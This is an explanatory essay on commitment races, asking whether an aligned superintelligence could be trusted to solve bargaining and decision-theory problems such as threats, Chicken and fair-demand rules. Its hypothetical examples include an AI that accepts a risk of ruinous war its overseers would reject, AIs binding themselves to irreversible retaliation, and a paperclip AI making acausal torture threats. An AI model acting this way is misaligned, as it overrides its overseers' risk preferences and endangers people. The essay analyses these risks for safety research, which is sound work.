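# Can an aligned superintelligence be relied on to solve commitment races and other decision-theoretic problems in time?

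## What a commitment race is

A commitment race is a situation in which each agent gains by committing itself before it learns what the others have committed to. A commitment is a step that binds an agent to a future course of action, even if that course later looks bad to it. It is credible if other parties can verify it or have good reason to believe it. Such commitments are common in ordinary bargaining. For example, a union leader who publicly promises her members that she will accept no less than five per cent has made it harder for herself to settle at four, and the employer knows this. Problems arise when both sides commit at once to incompatible demands.

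The idea comes from game theory, but much of the recent writing on it is by people worried about advanced AI. An AI system might bind itself early and far more firmly than a person can, with a great deal at stake. A common reply is that humans need not work on this because a superintelligence (an AI system much more capable than humans in practically every field) will solve it if it is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its human overseers want. The strength of that reply depends on what sort of problem a commitment race is. The literature is mostly forum posts and theory papers about idealised agents, with very little measurement.

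### Chicken and the steering wheel

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other on a narrow road. Each can swerve or keep straight ("dare"). Each cell of the table lists driver A's payoff first.

| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A dares** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A does better to swerve if B will dare (1 against 0), and to dare if B will swerve (4 against 3). A's choice therefore depends on the probability *p* that A assigns to B daring. Swerving has an expected value of 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 3 − 2*p*, and daring has an expected value of 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 4*p*, so A does better to dare when *p* is below one half. B makes the same calculation about A.

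Now suppose A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window while B is watching. A can no longer swerve, so B gets 1 by swerving and 0 by driving straight. B swerves, and A gets 4. A gained by removing one of its own options, but only because B saw it happen. If B hadn't seen it, B's beliefs would be unchanged and A would only have lost the ability to swerve.

If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same instant, each looks up to find that neither has a choice left, and they crash. Neither need have been foolish. A driver who puts the other's chance of daring at 20 per cent values daring at 3.2 and swerving at 2.6. If both drivers hold that estimate, both dare, and the crash is certain. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a forum post of 2023, makes the general point. A fight is always worse for both sides than some deal they could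 have struck, and many people infer that very intelligent agents would not fight. But the deal is better in hindsight, and the agents have to choose beforehand, under uncertainty about each other. (The post's author still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict for the most part, and objects only to the confidence with which people say so.)

Deciding whether to throw out the wheel is itself a game of Chicken. If one agent commits while the other waits, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both commit, each gets 0. If both wait and then agree to swerve, each gets 3. Commitment therefore moves the same game to an earlier time, when the players know less about each other.

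### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo (2019) gives the standard statement of the problem for AI in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety discussion. He says people had been thinking about the problem since 2009, and he set out to state it in general form.

His argument concerns consequentialists, a word he uses narrowly for agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and do not care how they came to face their options. If a robber holds a gun to such an agent's head, it compares losing its money with losing its life, and gives no weight to the fact that the robber created this choice out of malice.

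Kokotajlo calls an agent of this kind a bully, because it will threaten anyone it thinks may give in and won't retaliate. He also calls it a coward, because it adapts to whatever incentives others have set up, and so predictably yields to credible threats. In the steering-wheel story, A acts as the bully and throws out the wheel because it foresees that B, the coward, will swerve for a payoff of 1 and won't retaliate.

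Reputation usually limits such behaviour. Even a pure consequentialist will refuse to hand over its lunch money if doing so invites more bullying next week. Kokotajlo grants that this covers most ordinary circumstances, but he is concerned about cases where the stakes are high enough, or the effects on reputation weak enough, for a single encounter to outweigh later ones. He adds that repeated encounters do not guarantee a solution either. He cites the folk theorem, a result in game theory showing that patient players who meet repeatedly can settle into a very wide range of stable patterns, including ones that favour one player over another.

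The theorem also allows good patterns. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025) models two players who repeatedly divide a surplus and can commit to a demand at a cost. If their demands clash, they lose that period's surplus. If neither commits, the last peaceful division applies again, so a bad deal accepted today becomes a precedent. Pei proves that when the players are patient and the cost of committing is low, there are equilibria in which they commit to fair demands in almost every period. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that players will find those equilibria. The players can also recover from a clash because they bargain again the next period, whereas Kokotajlo worries about commitments that leave no next period.

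Among bullies and cowards, then, whoever commits first largely controls what the later party does. Each agent has a motive to commit early, but also a motive to wait, because an agent that has thought longer and learned more will make better commitments. Kokotajlo claims that the first motive pushes agents to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best, even if they take the second into account. He likens the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing, which grows the pot, or stopping the game and keeping the larger share. Both would gain from a long run of passing, but each gains by stopping one move before the other does.

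Kokotajlo argues that agents this clever may still fail to avoid the disaster, even though a human reader can see it coming. An agent may make its commitment before it is that clever, at least in the relevant ways, because waiting to become wiser puts it at a disadvantage in the race. This is the point in the post most relevant to whether a superintelligence can be relied on, because a superintelligence might understand commitment races perfectly and still be bound by a commitment that a less capable version of itself had made. An AI gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" might also fall for so many similar arguments that it would be harmless, but Kokotajlo replies that we can only hope for this and should not count on it.

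### Two AIs that punish bullying

His most concrete case has no aggressor. Two AIs think for a while about game theory and commitment races, and each then modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. But they define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand for more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they discover each other and end up in all-out war.

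Both solutions are respectable mathematical accounts of a fair deal. Nash's picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over no deal, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. They agree in symmetrical cases but can differ in others. Suppose two agents have 100 units to divide, and agent B has no use for more than 50 of them. Nash's solution gives each agent 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, because A could have hoped for twice as much as B. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to Nash's, they demand about 117 units in total, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

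Both commitments in this story were defensive, and a sensible designer might well have approved either one. Kokotajlo does not say that such an outcome is likely. He labels his post "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held" and ends it unsure whether the problem is big. He argues for working on it because the stakes are high, and for the same reason suggests that solving bargaining could matter more than giving AI the right values.

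### Why human experience may mislead

People rarely ruin each other this way. Serious threats are rare in daily life, and people give in to them even less often, which raises the question of why AI would be different. Kokotajlo's first answer is that software can make drastic commitments far more easily. A person cannot commit to lifelong revenge at will, but an AI could change its own code to punish a single offence forever. Others would also find such commitments easier to believe, especially if they could inspect or simulate the AI.

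*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which uses Kokotajlo's term, also warns that the methods agents use to make their promises believable make their threats believable too. For example, ransomware works better if the hacker can guarantee to restore the data once the victim pays. The report adds that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which is a reason to hand the decision over to an AI.

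Kokotajlo's other replies concern the restraints on bullying. Some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than any human. They may also care less about reputation, partly because the threats they face are more devastating and partly because they may not believe that a population of powerful agents is waiting to exploit a show of weakness. Brutal threats and costly fights also happen among humans, especially under anarchy, and he wants AI to do better than humans here.

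These replies are not equally strong. Software can certainly be rewritten, and this removes one of the things that keep human threats in check, although proving to an outsider that the code on display is the code in use is a separate problem. We can only guess what an AI would believe about its reputation.

### Three decision theories

Much of the later debate depends on decision theory, a standard for which choice is rational. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem. A player faces a clear box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before she chooses, a highly reliable predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it predicts that she will take only that box. Otherwise, it leaves the box empty.

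Causal decision theory judges a choice only by what it causes. The player's choice can't change what is already in the boxes. Whatever the chance that the opaque box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, so according to the theory, she should take both.

Evidential decision theory evaluates a choice by what it is evidence for, so it favours taking one box. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, a player who takes one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. A player who takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 plus the sure $1,000, or $11,000.

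An agent that follows updateless decision theory chooses the policy that would have looked best from an earlier standpoint and doesn't revise it in response to certain later information. Like the evidential theory, it recommends taking one box, but the two theories differ if the opaque box is replaced with a glass one. A player who can see the million gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, and since she already knows the contents, the causal and evidential theories both recommend doing so. But a predictor that foresees this choice will leave the box empty. The updateless player therefore takes only the million, because players with that policy are the ones who find the box full.

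An updateless driver who sees the other driver throw out his steering wheel need not treat it as a reason to swerve. If "never yield to a thrown wheel" looked like the best policy beforehand, she drives on, and a rival who foresees this has no reason to throw the wheel. Kokotajlo infers from this advantage that consequentialists have a strong incentive to make themselves updateless as soon as possible, which he compares to "making a bunch of commitments all at once". But judging from an earlier standpoint means judging with less knowledge. No real agent can see every logical consequence of what it knows, so it has to decide how long to think about game theory, and about what other agents' programs will do, before it fixes the standpoint from which it will judge everything else.

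The advantage disappears when both drivers have it. Two updateless agents each refuse to let knowledge of the other's demand influence their own. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that this puts them back in a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each will dare if its prior probability that the other will dare is low enough (below one half, with the payoffs above), and their priors may not match. Commitment races also don't require exotic decision theories. A driver who follows causal decision theory has good reason to throw out the steering wheel, because seeing this causes the other driver to swerve.

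### Threats from a distance

Once agents can predict each other, they may influence each other without ever exchanging a signal. This is acausal interaction, and an example in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post of April 2025, shows how it is supposed to work. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

A prosperous civilisation runs simulations of how history might have gone, and in some of them it finds an AI that cares only about making paperclips. This AI knows that some civilisations will simulate it, and it threatens to simulate and torture them once it is powerful enough, unless they make paperclips. The civilisation could switch the simulation off, but a similar AI presumably exists somewhere in a large universe and will still check whether the civilisation complied. The civilisation's researchers read the AI's code and find that it would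 carry out the threat, so they start making paperclips.

The two parties have had no contact. The civilisation learned of the threat by simulating the AI, and the AI learns how the civilisation responded by simulating the civilisation. The threat can work only on those who run such a simulation and might give in. If, before running any simulation, the civilisation had irrevocably committed to never conceding, the AI would have gained no paperclips by threatening it. But the post notes that the other side may also commit before it runs a simulation. Then both discover threats that neither can back down from, and both carry them out.

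Whether anything like this could happen is an open question. The example assumes that one party can model a distant superintelligence accurately enough to know its intentions, and Kokotajlo himself leaves open whether acausal trade will "turn out to be a real thing".

The example shows what "first" means in a commitment race. It depends on whether a party has learned of the other's commitment by the time it makes its own, not on the date, so the paperclip AI could exist a billion years before the civilisation or a billion years after it. Kokotajlo describes agents who learn about each other, each on its own subjective timeline, and who at every point submit to the commitments they know of by then. Likewise, if driver A throws out the wheel at noon and driver B does so five minutes later without having looked, neither went first.

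Knowledge can therefore be a handicap. The agent that understands its rival better is the one that has to adapt, so each has some reason to commit before it thinks too carefully about the other. Kokotajlo believes that acausal interaction increases this pressure, because many distant parties may in effect be observing an agent's thoughts, so the agent cannot bluff. The piece containing the paperclip example at first concluded the opposite, that an agent can take as long as it likes over its commitments if it refrains from simulating the others. But within days its author reported a possibly fatal flaw in the argument and no longer relied on the claim that acausal influence is easy to resist.

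### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma is an easier problem

Known remedies for failures to cooperate may not work for commitment races. The best-known such failure is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same payoffs as Chicken except that the two lowest are swapped. Players who both cooperate still get 3 each and a lone defector still gets 4, but a lone cooperator now gets 0 and two defectors get 1 each. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1 each instead of 3.

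Unconditional commitments don't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Committing to cooperate invites the other player to defect, and committing to defect changes nothing. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes earlier theoretical work in which each player commits to cooperate if the other does too, which makes mutual cooperation stable. Anyone who drops out gets 1 instead of 3. Programs that can read each other's code could make the same kind of commitment, and causal decision theory is enough to recommend it. Having to reveal strategies or source code is a practical difficulty, but all the players want the arrangement to work.

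Problems of this type are collective action problems, in which all the parties prefer the same cooperative outcome to their current one and lack only a way to reach it together. Chicken is a bargaining problem, in which several outcomes are better than conflict for everyone but the parties prefer different ones. In the table above, 3 and 3, 4 and 1, and 1 and 4 are all better than a crash for both drivers, but moving from one of these to another helps one driver and hurts the other. A's offer to swerve if B swerves won't work if B has decided to hold out for 4. Real cases can mix the two types. If the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma could toss a coin between mutual cooperation and an outcome in which only A defects, A would average 3.5 and B 1.5. Both would still do better than under mutual defection, and A might hold out for the coin toss.

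*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes collective action problems, which come from nature, from bargaining problems, which come from other agents. The distinction matters to anyone inclined to leave such problems to more capable AI. Greater capability helps with collective action problems because it supplies better tools for reaching a shared goal, such as programs that can verify each other's promises. In a bargaining problem, the same tools also make it easier to bind oneself to a demand, and the other side may have them too.

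## The case for leaving the problem to an aligned superintelligence

The case for deferral is the common argument that humans need not work on commitment races and similar problems because they can leave them to an aligned superintelligence. One reader made this case in a comment under *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. Most of the problems in the post looked to this reader like technical problems in decision theory and bargaining, which AIs should be good at solving. Future superintelligences will have very strong motives to solve them and will know the strategic situation at first hand, so the reader doubted that anything humans work out now would help much.

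### Why deferral is attractive

Conflict is wasteful, so capable agents have a reason to avoid it. Suppose two powers, A and B, contest 100 units of a resource. A fight would destroy 20 units and leave the winner with the other 80, and A has a 60 per cent chance of winning. A can expect 48 units from fighting, and B can expect 32. If they instead divide the resource 60 to 40, in line with their chances of winning, A is 12 units better off than if they fought, and B is 8 units better off. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the post, calls this a "mock fight" deal.

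Such a deal may fail because each side may overstate its strength and the other may be unable to check. They can still reach a deal if they disagree somewhat about who would win. If A puts its chance of winning at 65 per cent and B puts its own at 45 per cent, they expect 52 and 36 units from fighting, or 88 in total, so 100 units are enough to satisfy both. A deal becomes impossible only when the two estimates add up to more than 125 per cent. A superintelligence should be better than any human government at estimating these chances and at devising inspections that both sides trust.

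An aligned superintelligence would also have a reason to keep its demands moderate. DiGiovanni points out that fair demands are generally less risky than aggressive ones because more kinds of agents will accept them. He doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm.

If the superintelligence is aligned, it will use these skills on our behalf, much as a good lawyer negotiates for a client who has never studied bargaining. The client would usually be unwise to devise a strategy alone and tell the lawyer to follow it.

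Human researchers have made slow progress. In September 2020, more than a decade after people began thinking about the problem, Kokotajlo added a note to *The Commitment Races problem* calling it one of the most important things to be thinking about. The people who study it still don't agree on a solution. A supporter of deferral can argue that they should work on alignment instead. If alignment fails, no AI will use their solution for our benefit, and if it succeeds, the AI can find the solution itself. Their work looks wasted either way, at least if nothing important happens before the superintelligence arrives.

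### A defence and its revisions

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues outright for leaving the problem to an aligned superintelligence. It tells the story of a civilisation that already has one when it discovers a threat inside a simulation. The author thinks the remedy is simple once one considers the problem properly, and that the superintelligence will "surely" help us apply it before we run any large simulations.

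The author argues that agents are under little time pressure to commit, and that bargainers, unlike the drivers in Chicken, can moderate their demands. The post offers a rule for dividing a pie under which demands that overlap slightly destroy only a little of it. A large overlap would still destroy a lot, but the author replies that "superintelligent beings are not stupid" and will understand each other's biases, and their own, and find the middle. The author doesn't derive where that middle lies, and instead trusts superintelligences to guess well.

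The post also considers "rocks", agents so simple and rigid that nobody can negotiate with them. Others seemingly must give a rock whatever it demands, which would reward anyone who became one quickly. The post argues that a rock is either stupid and therefore powerless, or made by a more intelligent agent, in which case others are really bargaining with its maker. It adds that no powerful agent can convince others that it has become a rock before they make their own commitments.

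On 13 April 2025 the author became less certain and put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent. The solution requires each party to choose a commitment without accidentally imagining the other so accurately that the other's threats begin to affect it. This may be difficult, because an agent can hardly decide how much to demand without thinking about what the other side would accept.

Three days later the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose an agent has committed to refusing unfair demands, and is considering an exception for any rock that became one before learning that the agent would make this exception. Yielding to such a rock is better than mutual ruin, and the exception doesn't tempt anyone to become a rock, because it doesn't cover those who did so in order to exploit it. So the agent gains by adding the exception, at least in a first encounter, which may be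 the only one. But if careful agents all add it, then agents that became rocks without thinking that far ahead get what they demand. A rash commitment then benefits an agent that makes it without knowing about the benefit, and the race may begin again.

The flaw matters for deferral because it puts the agent that understands more at a disadvantage. A superintelligence that follows the reasoning adds the exception and yields, while a cruder agent that never thought of the exception wins.

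The author still thought that the pie rule might keep a small overlap from escalating into disaster, and also took seriously a commenter's different defence, that refusing a rock's ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to become a rock and so makes such decisions rarer. This works only if the refusal can influence minds that may be too simple to simulate the refusing agent. The author first thought this impossible, then suggested that a complex mind might decide using simple algorithms that a simpler mind could imagine. But the author was now less sure that commitment races end fairly.

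These revisions count against the claim that the problem is easy, but they do not refute the case for deferral, since a superintelligence might find a solution that a forum writer missed. The author also never meant to leave everything to the AI. The post recommends steering a superintelligence towards acausal trade, in the hope that even a misaligned one would then bargain with friendly superintelligences elsewhere and cause less suffering. Humans would have to make that choice in advance, and the author says that whether they should depends on how real the threat of commitment races is.

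### Handing the question itself to an AI

The idea of leaving a hard philosophical question to an AI is older, and was first applied to values. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a superintelligence. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, and act where those wishes agreed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. The designers specify a process for finding out what is good, instead of writing down the answer themselves, and leave the AI to follow it.

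Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, extends this approach to decision theory in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. He starts by defining the value of a possible world *w*:

*U*(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection.

An AI might then choose the action *a* with the highest expected value, E[*U*(*w*) | do(*a*)]. But this formula means nothing definite until someone has interpreted "do(*a*)" and assigned probabilities to the possible worlds. A causal decision theorist and an evidential one would interpret it differently, so a designer who completes the formula has already chosen a decision theory. Christiano would rather not choose yet, so he assigns values to actions directly:

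*U*′(*a*) = how good I would judge *a* to be after an idealised process of reflection.

The AI now picks the action with the highest expected *U*′. In Newcomb's problem, for example, it would estimate whether the person it serves would, after long reflection, approve of taking both boxes. Choosing a decision theory becomes part of that reflection, and Christiano expects the AI to behave sensibly while it is still unsure of the result.

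A made-up example shows how this could produce caution. Suppose an AI can bind itself irrevocably to a demand. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that, on reflection, it would value this step at 10, and a 30 per cent chance that it would consider the step a disaster worth −100. The expected value is 7 − 30, or −23, so the AI waits if waiting is worth 0. If it were instead 95 per cent confident that it would value the step at 10, the expected value would be 9.5 − 5, or 4.5, and it would bind itself, whether or not its confidence was justified.

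A commitment race also lowers the value of waiting. If a rival is likely to commit in the meantime, waiting might be worth −30, and then the AI should bind itself even at 70 per cent confidence. Christiano's essay doesn't consider a rival, so it leaves open whether behaving sensibly in the interim would be enough in a race.

Christiano acknowledges that under his proposal the AI still has to do all the hard reasoning about its actions, and that the proposal only saves the designers from committing themselves to a philosophical definition. The idealised reflection would also have to be good enough to foresee what each action leads to. He doesn't think this is a big problem, because the reflection needs to be only as wise as the AI, which can't act on consequences it can't anticipate. He is less sure how real systems will work. They probably won't just calculate a value for every possible action,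 since they also have to decide how to think, and they may work best if their parts are organised around maximising the expected value of worlds. It is unclear whether the parts could be organised around *U*′ instead.

He considers this the best reason to study decision theory now, though a weaker and subtler one than people often assume. He ends the Arbital essay "not yet convinced that we can't delegate decision theory to an AI". This puts the burden of proof on those who think we can't, without claiming that delegation is safe.

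### Five assumptions

The case for deferral depends on five assumptions. Each of the invented examples below drops one of them and keeps the other four.

1. A solution exists. By this I mean a way of bargaining that agents have reason to adopt before they know each other's commitments, and that keeps them out of disaster. Suppose there is none. Two aligned superintelligences are dividing 100 units, and each thinks it 90 per cent likely that the other will settle for whatever is left. Demanding 70 is then worth 63 units, and demanding 50 is worth at most 50. Both demand 70, and both end up with nothing. Each estimate may have been reasonable on the evidence, and more intelligence would not have supplied a better method, because there wasn't one.

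2. A superintelligence would find the solution. An AI may surpass humans in physics and programming but still follow a bad rule in bargaining, such as always learning as much as possible about the other side before making a demand. A rival foresees this and commits to taking 90 of the 100 units. The overseers can see that this is a bad deal, but neither they nor their AI have discovered the procedure that would have prevented it.

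3. The AI's alignment covers the relevant attitudes, such as its attitude to risk and its decision theory. Suppose the AI knows a safe procedure that guarantees humanity 50 units. It prefers a 95 per cent chance of 60 units and a 5 per cent chance of a ruinous war, which it counts as 0, because the average is 57. Its overseers would much rather have the certain 50. The AI is trying to serve them and has made no slip in its arithmetic, so it sees nothing to ask them about. DiGiovanni worries about behaviour of this sort, which is rational by the AI's standards but not cautious enough by ours.

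4. Consulting the overseers would catch any remaining errors. An AI asks for permission to bind itself never to give in to threats. It has wrongly inferred that its overseers would want it to refuse even a neighbour who demands compensation for real damage and threatens force. The overseers don't think of that case. The request sounds prudent, so they approve it, and some years later such a neighbour appears.

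5. All of this happens before anyone makes an irreversible commitment. Suppose that a government, on the advice of a less capable AI, has already installed a system of automatic retaliation that nobody can switch off. The superintelligence that comes later understands bargaining, shares its overseers' attitudes and consults them about everything. It can explain why the system was a mistake, but it can't remove it.

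If each of the five assumptions has a 90 per cent chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. If they are not independent, it could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent, depending on how much their failures coincide. To be 99 per cent sure that all five hold, assuming independence, one would need to be about 99.8 per cent sure of each.

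These figures measure how strongly the argument supports its conclusion, and the chance of avoiding disaster may be higher than these figures. For example, an AI that understands bargaining poorly may face a rival that makes modest demands, or the circumstances that would trigger an irreversible threat may never arise.

### Probable success and reliable success

One can therefore believe that a superintelligence will probably solve the problem and still deny that we can rely on it to do so. DiGiovanni, a leading critic of the case for deferral, holds roughly this position. He too expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophe, but less confidently than is usual. Possible minds vary a great deal, and some AIs may have values or beliefs that make a risk of war seem worth taking.

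He made the same distinction in his reply to the reader who wanted to leave these problems to the AIs. He agreed that some of them "can indeed safely be deferred", though fewer than the reader suggested. But if early AIs might get into commitment races, he wrote, it would be complacent to expect that the AIs will definitely be better at thinking about those races than humans who have specialised in the subject. He objects to the word "definitely", so his objection would stand even if the AIs were very likely to be better.

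How certain we must be of success before relying on a superintelligence depends on how bad failure would be. A 95 per cent chance of success is plenty for a negotiation that the parties can reopen next year. If a commitment could destroy most of what both sides value and nobody can undo it, reducing the remaining 5 per cent may be worth a lot of effort. The 75 per cent estimate in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* would leave a one in four chance of failure. It also covers only whether the author's own solution works, and the author made that estimate three days before reporting the flaw.

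## Whether there is a solution to find

The first assumption behind the case for deferral is that a solution exists. Nobody has proved or disproved this. One of the two main candidates is a rule for responding to unfair demands. The other, updatelessness, is a way of making decisions that is meant to remove the advantage of committing first.

### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

The fair-demand rule is to demand a fair share and refuse unfair offers, more often the more unfair they are. Yudkowsky explains it with the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer says how to divide a sum and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about the money offered will accept any amount above zero, so a proposer who knows this can demand nearly everything.

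Suppose they are dividing a pie of 10 and the responder thinks 5 each is fair. If the proposer demands 6, she accepts with a probability of just under 5/6. The proposer can then expect just under 5 (6 × 5/6), so demanding 5 would have earned slightly more. For any demand *x* above 5, she accepts with a probability of just under 5/*x*. The table leaves out the "just under".

| Proposer demands | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
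|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.6 |

The proposer gains nothing by demanding more than a fair share. Yudkowsky argues that committing early doesn't help either, because the responder's chance of refusing depends only on the size of the demand. The responder refuses just often enough to make unfair demands unprofitable, and Yudkowsky sees no need for it to seek revenge as well. Two agents who follow the rule and agree about what is fair always reach a deal.

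When the responder meets a proposer who has already committed to 9, the rule gives her about 0.56 on average, and she would have got 1 by accepting. But if everyone knew that she accepts whatever is left, everyone would leave her 1, whereas a proposer who adapts to the rule leaves her 5. If a fraction *r* of proposers have already committed to 9 and the rest adapt, the rule gives her an average of 0.56*r* + 5(1 − *r*). That is more than 1 as long as *r* is below 90 per cent, so the rule can be better for her than giving in even if most proposers have already committed.

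### What the rule leaves unsolved

A rule can be good for the agent who follows it and still leave a lot of conflict. A proposer who has committed to 9 is refused about four times in nine, and then both sides get nothing. The rule makes such commitments unprofitable if the proposer knows about it in time, but it can't undo a commitment the proposer made while expecting a responder more willing to accept.

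Conflict also remains when nobody is trying to take advantage. Suppose each side sincerely believes its fair share is 6 of the 10. The proposer asks for 6, but the responder thinks the proposer deserves only 4, so she accepts with a probability of just under 4/6, and about one deal in three fails. The two AIs in Kokotajlo's story, one loyal to Nash's idea of fairness and the other to Kalai and Smorodinsky's, would do a little better. If A asks for 67 of the 100 units and B thinks A should have 50, B accepts about three times in four. This is much better than certain war, but still very bad if each failure is a war.

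More intelligence might not remove such disagreements. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten doesn't change how it behaves, so different agents' utilities have no common scale, and "an equal share" of utility has no obvious meaning. When Yudkowsky wrote about bargaining between agents with different ideas of fairness, he assumed a "magical" definition of the fair outcome and asked what to do with it.

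Proposers may also expect some responders to accept anything. If even a few do, demanding 9 earns the full 9 from them and only slightly less than 5 from followers of the rule, so it beats demanding 5. Followers could refuse more often. If they accepted a demand for 9 only one time in three, it would earn 3 from them, and demanding 9 would beat demanding 5 only if more than a third of all responders accepted anything. But followers would then refuse committed proposers two times in three. Yudkowsky made a related point in a comment on his own post about bargaining, writing that the penalty for overreaching has to be steep enough that a few exploitable agents don't make overreaching worthwhile.

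So far, both sides have lost only the pie when a deal fails. If each side also loses 10, the responder can refuse less often. A proposer who demands 9 and gets it with probability *p* expects 9*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which equals 5 when *p* is about 79 per cent, so refusing slightly more than one time in five is enough. But the responder has to know how bad conflict would be for the proposer. If this proposer would lose nothing beyond the pie, it expects about 7 from demanding 9, which is again better than demanding 5.

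In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni considers the belief that one can "just commit to a fair demand" the most important misconception he addresses, because it is so common. Even if everyone who wants a fair deal has the same deal in mind, he argues, committing to it solves the whole problem only if virtually all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining do the same, or if those who don't will choose their own policy as the best response to that commitment. He finds neither condition plausible. An agent that commits to a fair demand deliberately refuses to adapt its policy to the other side's, because it doesn't want to be a pushover, so it has little reason to be confident that the other side will adapt. An aggressive agent can likewise reason that many others will comply with its demand as long as the demand is unconditional.

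A reader objected that an agent might have other reasons to moderate its demands, such as good evidence that most agents accept only roughly fair deals. DiGiovanni agreed that this matters, but replied that evidence of firm commitments can also be a reason not to insist on fairness with everyone, since doing so is risky if some agents have already committed to high demands.

### Ever worse counteroffers

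Two sides that honestly disagree about fairness need something better than a one-in-three chance of getting nothing. Yudkowsky suggested a remedy in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players can read each other's source code, which lets them make binding agreements. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Over the four rounds, each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

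Suppose the other player will cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth if you cooperate in all four. You would get 9 and it would get 14. Although 9 is more than 8, Yudkowsky thinks you should refuse, because anyone who reads your code and sees that you would accept will never offer you anything better.

But the other player may sincerely think that 11 for you and 13 for itself is fair. Accepting that deal would reward others for adopting self-serving ideas of fairness. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than under the bargain you consider fair. For example, you can safely accept 10 for you and 11 for the other player. It gets less than the 12 it would have had under your idea of fairness, so it gains nothing by disagreeing with you. You also get less than the 11 you would have had under its idea of fairness, but both of you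 still do better than 8.

He turns this into a procedure. Each side lists offers, starting with the outcome it considers fair. Each later offer is worse for both sides, but reduces its own payoff by more than the other side's. His example begins with 100 each, then 98 for oneself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The lists should meet at an outcome better than outright conflict unless one side has a very skewed idea of fairness.

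Suppose A and B have 200 units to divide and conflict is worth 0 to both. A thinks 100 each is fair and uses the list above. B thinks it should get 110 and A 90, and it also gives up two units for every one it takes from the other side. After ten steps, both offer 80 for A and 90 for B. B would have received 100 if it had shared A's idea of fairness, so its claim to 10 extra units left it 10 units worse off and A 20 worse off. In general, if B claims *s* extra units and A claims none, B ends up with 100 − *s* and A with 100 − 2*s*, as long as both amounts are better than conflict.

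Commenters noticed that 30 of the 200 units have disappeared. Stuart Armstrong, another researcher, proposed giving each player what the *other* thinks is that player's fair share. A would then get 90 and B would get 100, which is better for both. But under Armstrong's scheme, a player's own idea of fairness affects only what the other receives, so it can threaten to shrink the other's share without reducing its own. One commenter imagined "pirates", agents who choose the outcome that hurts the other player whenever they are otherwise indifferent. Even a small penalty of Yudkowsky's kind would deter pirates, so some waste is apparently needed to discourage greed and spite.

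*Cooperative Oracles*, a later post, formalizes Yudkowsky's idea. It gives each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. These sets are part of the setup, so the formal version also starts from ideas of fairness that the players already have.

DiGiovanni agrees that the procedure has attractive properties once both sides have joined it, but he argues that one side may have reason not to join. He imagines an aligned AI called Friendly and a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy is very confident that without the procedure Friendly will back down, and it doesn't mind conflict very much. It expects that if it agrees to the procedure, Friendly will make a more aggressive demand, knowing that they will avoid the worst kind of conflict, so Clippy opts out.

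The 200-unit example shows how this could be rational. Suppose Clippy demands 130. Friendly doesn't know this when it makes its own commitment, and it either settles for 70 or holds out for 100. Without the procedure, holding out leads to conflict and both get 0. With it, Clippy's claim to 30 extra units leaves Clippy with 70 and Friendly with 40. Clippy thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Friendly will settle for 70 without the procedure, so it expects 0.9 × 130, or 117. If joining didn't affect Friendly's choice, Clippy would expect 117 + 0.1 × 70, or 124, and it would join. But the procedure makes holding out less dangerous for Friendly. If Clippy thinks that Friendly would then hold out half the time, it expects only 100 from joining, which is less than the 117 it expects without the procedure.

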